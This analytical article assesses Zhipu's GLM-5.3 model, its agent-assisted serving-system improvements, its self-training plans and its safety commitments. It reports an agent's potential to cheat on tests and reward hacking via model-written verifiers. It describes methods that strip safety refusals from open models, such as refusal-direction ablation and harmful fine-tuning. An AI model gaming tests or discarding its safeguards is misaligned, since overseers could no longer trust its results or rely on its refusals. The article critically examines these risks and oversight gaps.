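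KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second in independent testing on FrontierSWE, with an average rank of 4.50 compared with 2.88 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was fifth. Since GLM-5.4 was released without benchmark results, these remain the most useful figures for long programming jobs.

Other scores are more uneven. GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but far lower on the newer version 3.0, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities, but on ExploitBench, which requires a working attack, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. By these results, GLM-5.3 was closer to Tang's professional hacker at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

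In one security test of 1,507 tasks, Zhipu removed the software's version history and blocked all but a few essential websites "to prevent the agent from cheating", according to the GLM-5.3 model card. Otherwise, the agent could have looked up the official repair and scored well without finding anything itself. The same problem arises in training, because rewarding a model for passing a test also rewards any trick it uses to pass.

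### The self-improvement result of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Tang announced on X that GLM-5.3 had helped improve the serving system for GLM-5.3-Flash, the software that runs the finished model for users. GLM-5.3 drove an "Infra Agent" (infrastructure agent) that worked on the system with Zhipu's engineers. GLM-5.3-Flash is a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 that also handles images and uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token.

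The system ran on more than 100,000 Chinese AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's calculations. Export restrictions give Zhipu a strong reason to use these chips, but they were difficult to work with. Memory and the connections between chips were limited, some basic software was missing, and engineers often had to guess what the documentation meant, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Two weeks after the model first ran on the chips, they were handling all of its production traffic.

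According to Tang, throughput, the amount of work the whole system completes in a given time, rose 3.2 times. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) reports both that number and "about 3 times" for the finished system. The Chinese wording could mean a rise by 3.2 times or to 3.2 times the baseline. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) says throughput rose to 3 times the baseline, so Tang's figure most likely means 3.2 times the baseline, and the 3 is rounded down.

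The baseline was an early version on immature software, where large gains are easier to find. 爱范儿 makes a more informative comparison, reporting that the cost per token ended up close to that of mainstream Nvidia systems. Outsiders can't easily check this because Zhipu had named no chipmaker and published no throughput or power figures when it released the model, as Alderson pointed out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*.

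### Dense feedback and one repair

Tang said the agent got stuck mainly because it didn't know why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A message that throughput has fallen by 20% doesn't identify the faulty layer or show what to measure next, and a full test of the system takes hours. In reinforcement learning, such limited feedback is called a sparse reward.

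Zhipu's engineers gave the agent what they call dense feedback through tools it could use as needed. Some tools checked whether a calculation was correct, while others recorded where the system spent its time or compared two options under given conditions. Each result had to be easy to obtain, objectively checkable and tied to a specific part of the code. Giving the model all the logs would not have met that standard.

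One repair concerned the key-value (KV) cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Zhipu's system uses separate groups of chips to read a prompt and to write the answer, so it must move the cache from one group to the other. A library called DeepEP sends tokens to the model's experts. The two jobs should overlap, but the agent found that they did not, and that the transfer sometimes added more than 30% overhead.

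The agent followed the function calls from Python into C++, a faster language used for demanding work. Python has a global lock that lets only one thread (one of several jobs running in the same program) execute Python code at a time. C++ code can release the lock while it works, but the code for communication within a machine never released it. The transfer had to wait for a lock that the other job did not need. Once the code released the lock, the overhead fell below 1%.

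The agent also made one piece of code 1.71 times faster by removing a calculation that the code repeated four times. A third repair corrected rounding errors that built up over long texts. The maintainers of Flash Linear Attention, a public software project, accepted this repair into their code, so outsiders can inspect it.

These repairs explain only part of the threefold gain. If the transfer took 30% of total time, removing it makes the system about 1.4 times faster. Even if the repaired code accounted for all the remaining time, which is very unlikely, both repairs together would make the system about 2.4 times faster (1.4 × 1.71). The rest must come from other changes, such as storing the cache at lower numerical precision. According to Yicai, Tang said the agent did most of the work, but neither 爱范儿 nor 凤凰网 specifies how much the agent and the engineers each contributed to those other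 changes.

### How much of a loop it is

东方财富网's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) went further and reported that the agent had completed the system's design, debugging and optimisation. Tang himself wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" already existed, in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. People still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change.

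A sceptic could call this just automated engineering, because the agent made GLM-5.3-Flash cheaper to run but didn't change the model's abilities. The hardware also limits this kind of progress. If a system already uses 40% of its hardware's capacity, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

Making a model faster to serve can also help to build the next one, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. In the 2024 work on ChatGLM, generation took up more than 80% of PPO training time. If it took exactly 80% and became 3.2 times faster, the whole training run would be about 2.2 times faster. That would contribute to AI research if the training system could use the same improvements, but the gain would happen only once unless the next model found another of similar size.

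Tang's answer to the sceptics is that every task the agent completes can be used to train its successors. Engineering problems with checkable solutions are the kind of material today's post-training needs. To test this, Zhipu could train one model with these tasks and another without them, then compare how well each improves an unfamiliar system. The September announcement included no such comparison, so it offers much stronger evidence that the agent can complete these tasks than that training on them improves its successors.

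### The money and the plan

Days before the announcement, Zhipu had raised new money partly for this purpose. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the company said in a stock exchange filing that it expected net proceeds of about HK$39.3 billion from shares and convertible bonds. About 60%, or HK$23.5 billion, is for the next GLM model, a system called "fully self-training", and computing infrastructure.

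Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026) lists both next-generation models and the self-training system as uses for the 60%, so 凤凰网 overstates the case when it reports that the whole 60% is aimed at recursive self-improvement. There is no separate figure for self-improvement, and much of the money would presumably go on chips that Zhipu needs anyway. The company expects to spend all the proceeds by 30 June 2028, about when Tang's two-year Touch High plan ends.

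In the filing, fully self-training means the next GLM model trains in environments built by the previous one. Models would produce their own training data by competing with each other and checking the results, and people would inspect samples. Agents would turn real work into practice tasks, attempt them, and write the programs that verify the answers. They would also help optimise the training and serving systems, the only one of these areas that the September result covers.

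Letting models write the verifiers is the riskiest part. Engineers built the feedback for the Infra Agent, and a wrong calculation or a slow transfer is fairly easy to detect. When a model writes both the task and the test, it can make the same mistake in each, and its successor will earn a reward for repeating it. The 2024 reward model was checked against human choices and still got about a third of them wrong. Under the new plan people would see only samples, so catching errors would depend heavily on how many they inspect and whether they can recognise a bad test when the task is beyond them.

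## What Tang and Zhipu have said, promised and done about safety

In his letter of July 2026, Tang wrote that of the four areas in the Touch High plan, he most wanted to stress "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理). He argued that superintelligence and superalignment, the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, must advance together. In his view, once a technology can change the course of civilisation, people will only be allowed to keep using it if it is safe. He noted that developers abroad had held back their strongest models from full release because of the risks.

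The letter also contains more specific promises. Zhipu would make human ethics, social norms and national law the axioms of the model's "value function", rather than rely on safety patches added from outside. It would put resources on the order of ten billion (百亿级) into mechanistic interpretability, which TechNode identified as the plan's major direction for safety research. It would take part in international AI governance and work against misuse.

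In its account of Tang's 2024 ICLR talk, Zhipu promised that GLM-4.5 and its successors would build on superintelligence and superalignment, with considerable progress in AI safety. GLM-4.5 came out the following year, and the safety evidence in its technical report came from a multiple-choice test.

### Ethics in the value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its present situation s:

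V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Each r is a reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A network learns this estimate from experience, so engineers have no obvious place to write an axiom into it. In PPO, the method Zhipu used for ChatGLM, the value network guides training but is not part of the finished chatbot. Tang's phrase makes more sense if it refers to the rewards, meaning that Zhipu would train the model to behave ethically.

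One way to do this is to subtract a penalty for harm:

reward = helpfulness − λ × harm

If λ is 2, a dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 5 and a harm of 1 scores 3 and beats a refusal that scores 1. Helpfulness should not be able to outweigh an axiom in this way. The stricter method maximises helpfulness only among answers whose harm stays below a fixed limit, so it rules out the dangerous answer however helpful it is. But another network still has to estimate the harm, and it could be as unreliable as Zhipu's 2024 reward model.

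The axioms could also conflict, and Tang doesn't rank them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. A model trained to follow those rules will refuse some political questions, which has little to do with whether it would help someone build a weapon. Many people who download GLM models live under different laws.

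Tang's objection to external patches is easier to defend for open-weight models. A filter on Zhipu's servers can't protect a copy running on someone else's computer, so any protection has to be in the weights. For the API, though, giving up filters would be a mistake. If training fails to stop 5% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 10% of those, 0.5% get through. In practice more would get through, because a disguised request may fool both, but the filter would still stop some requests that training misses.

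### Ten billion for interpretability

Tang wants to trace the "neuron logic" behind a model's decisions and turn a black box into a transparent system. A common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity x into a few recognisable features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the model's internal space, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most of the f's are zero at any moment. Researchers then strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they expect. For safety, they hope to detect, for example, when a model has identified a task as a test, even if its answer gives no sign of it.

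Tang names no currency or deadline for the money, and "resources" could include computing power that Zhipu would buy anyway. Ten billion US dollars is hard to believe, since it would be about twice what the company raised in September. Ten billion Hong Kong dollars, about a quarter of the September total, is possible but would still be enormous for one research field. Zhipu assigned about 60% of the September money to its next model, self-training and computing infrastructure, but the reported uses of its two fundraisings include no separate figure for interpretability.

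Companies can easily drop such promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years, but it dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024. Zhipu's promise would be easier to check if the company named a team, published a budget or regularly released papers on the internal workings of GLM models.

Superalignment would need more than interpretability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested one approach by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With the paper's best method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than the weaker model but below its own full ability. The experiment is meant to resemble people supervising a superhuman system, but researchers could check GPT-4's answers and might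 not be able to check a superhuman system's.

### Self-improvement and human oversight

In early November 2026, Tang called recursive self-improvement an important research direction for reaching AGI, but said everyone involved had to help keep it safe, according to DIGITIMES's *智譜AI創辦人：RSI是實現AGI重要方向 安全仍須優先* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang expects such systems to transform research and create new risks for human oversight.

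The emphasis has changed since July. In the letter's passage on self-training, he wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models and that evolution should break free of the physical limits of human engineers. Those limits are also a safeguard, because an engineer who has to read a change before it goes live slows the process and can stop it.

In the September work on Zhipu's serving system, people still reviewed every high-risk change. Tang added that the engineers' role was shifting from solving problems to designing feedback, 凤凰网 reported. That can be good oversight if the feedback measures the right things. The weak point is that someone must first decide which changes are high-risk. If an agent produces 1,000 changes a day and people read only the 20 rated riskiest, they will miss a dangerous change that looks routine. Tang has not given a rule for sorting changes by risk.

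The letter proposes confining self-modifying systems to a secure sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to anything important. Sandboxing limits what a system can do during training, but it does not show whether the resulting model is safe to release. An agent that works for months on real projects also has to leave the sandbox eventually.

### Safety through openness

Tang's most distinctive safety claim is that real security comes from building, sharing and supervising AI in the open rather than from technical barriers. He also argues that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be revocable at any time under a few rules. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, observes that this reverses the usual reasoning about security.

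Open weights do have some safety benefits. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities without the developer's permission, and can study its internal computations, which an API usually hides. Customers can run it on their own machines and keep their data there. Zhipu's reports contain little safety testing, so open weights also let others do some of the testing the company has left out.

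But a flaw in an open model is harder to fix than one in open-source software. When a program has a flaw, its maintainers publish a repair and most users install it. If a model turns out to give good instructions for an attack, the developer can train a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one, and nobody can monitor what they do with it.

They can also remove its safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company could add checks. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through a service the developer controls.

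Retraining isn't even necessary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one direction, r, that largely controlled refusal, and removed it from the activity x:

new x = x − (x · r) r

Here r has length 1, and x · r is the size of x's component along r. The models then mostly stopped refusing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. None of the 13 was a GLM model, but they came from several developers and had up to 72 billion parameters. The result is a problem for both of Tang's main promises, because training had put the refusals into the weights, as he recommends, and interpretability research showed how to remove them.

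The best reply is that one more open model may add little to the danger. Attackers already have other open models, search engines and ways around the safeguards of closed ones. If those help them as much as GLM would, withholding GLM deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool without protecting anyone. Defenders can also use GLM to find and repair vulnerabilities in their own software.

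This reply is convincing for an ordinary model but less so for the best open one, which offers something other open models don't. Zhipu advertises GLM-5.3's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and Tang wants a model that works like a professional hacker around the clock. A reasonable compromise would be to give defenders early access and release the weights once they have had time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

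Zhipu's recent conduct is closer to that compromise than to the letter. It held back GLM-5.4's API for a safety assessment and the weights for longer, which only makes sense if release can increase the risk.

The Chinese government may also limit how open Zhipu can be. Popa notes that shortly before the July letter became public, Reuters reported that officials were weighing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. The delay in releasing GLM-5.4's weights could be due to government restrictions, but it could also be due to Zhipu's caution or a wish to protect its sales, so it is poor evidence of a change in policy.

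Tang writes that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy, and that Zhipu should advance far enough to safeguard national security. A few lines later he promises that what it achieves will belong to all humanity. The two aims are compatible as long as the Chinese government wants Chinese models to spread abroad. If the government decides that the best models are strategic assets, Tang will have to choose between the two aims, though a company based in Beijing may have little choice.

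### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. The British government's text lists companies as the signatories, so the promise binds Zhipu regardless of Tang's or Zhang Peng's personal views.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the developer reduces them, and to explain how they would stay below them. If they could not stay below the thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

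The thresholds are the most important part of the agreement, because without them a developer can call any test result acceptable after the fact. In the case of Tang's hacker, Zhipu could decide in advance not to release the weights of a model that can break into a typical company's network without human help. It would need a realistic test of that ability, a margin for error and a person with the authority to stop the release. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, the test that requires working attacks, isn't enough by itself to show whether the model crosses such a threshold.

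Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu missed that deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists 12 companies with published policies, but not Zhipu. Tang's July 2026 letter, which is supposed to set out the company's approach to safety, contains no threshold and does not mention the Seoul commitments.

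The commitments are voluntary, with no inspections or fines, so nobody can penalise Zhipu for not publishing a framework. They allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. That exception can justify a short framework, but it hardly justifies publishing none. Zhipu may well have unpublished internal rules, but outsiders can't hold it to those.

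The attitude in Tang's letter also conflicts with the Seoul pledge. He ends the letter by writing that not reaching the summit is failure and that the trend is irreversible. But a company that takes the pledge seriously has to accept that it might one day choose to stop before reaching the summit.

### The Beijing red lines and the Chinese industry pledges

Two months before Seoul, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. Zhang Peng signed their statement, but Tang did not. Under the first red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others concern AI systems that seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their developers.

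The September self-improvement work does not cross the first line, since engineers set the goals and approved the risky changes. "Fully self-training" comes closer to crossing it. If people only inspect samples of what the models produce, they have approved the process in general but not most of its steps, and the statement is unclear about whether that is enough. Tang's professional hacker raises a similar question about cyberattacks, because a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own for weeks has much of the ability the signatories wanted to rule out.

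In December 2024, Zhipu was also among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and research frontier risks. These commitments are useful, and most are easier to carry out than the Seoul pledge because they don't require a company to say when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

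### Outside ratings

The best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute collects public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

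Zhipu received a D in that edition, up from an F in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C+, and no company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers keeping control of very powerful systems. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that Zhipu became safer.

The method favours companies that publish a lot. A company with good internal controls but few public documents will get a low grade, and one that publishes a good framework but ignores it may get a higher grade than it deserves. The institute acknowledged in July 2025 that publishing voluntary rules is less customary in China, where government regulation plays a larger role. That is a fair defence of Zhipu on some indicators, but it does not excuse the missing safety framework, which the company had promised to publish.

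### The ZCode uploads

In September 2026, a technical blogger called ferstar found that ZCode, Zhipu's programming tool, was secretly uploading users' projects. *智谱唐杰，为什么急了？* (元变量, 2026) reports that whenever a user was logged in, the desktop program packed up the entire working folder in the background, encrypted it and sent it to storage on Alibaba's cloud. In ferstar's example, a 10-gigabyte project became a 313-megabyte archive consisting almost entirely of core assets.

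Any programming tool that uses a model on a remote server has to send it some code, but ZCode sent an archive with much more, including the project's full version history, stored copies of large files and the program's global settings. Version histories often contain passwords and keys that developers deleted years ago. Users couldn't open the archive because Zhipu's server supplied the key to encrypt it and kept the only key that could decrypt it.

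Zhipu apologised twice and asked two outside organisations to witness its remedial work. They were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and the security company NSFOCUS. 元变量 considers the response prompt but believes the damage to trust will last, whatever the motive. ZCode had more than two million users, and programming subscriptions were central to Zhipu's shift from one-off model sales to recurring revenue. Revenue from its open platform and API in the first half of 2026 was about 28 times what it had been a year earlier.

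The incident is evidence about data protection rather than alignment, because the desktop program sent the files and no GLM model decided to take them. It still matters for Zhipu's other promises, because the company had pledged to protect data less than two years earlier and its internal checks failed to stop a fairly crude violation. Tang could fairly point out that outside scrutiny caught the problem, as he says it should, but this happened only after the files had left users' computers.
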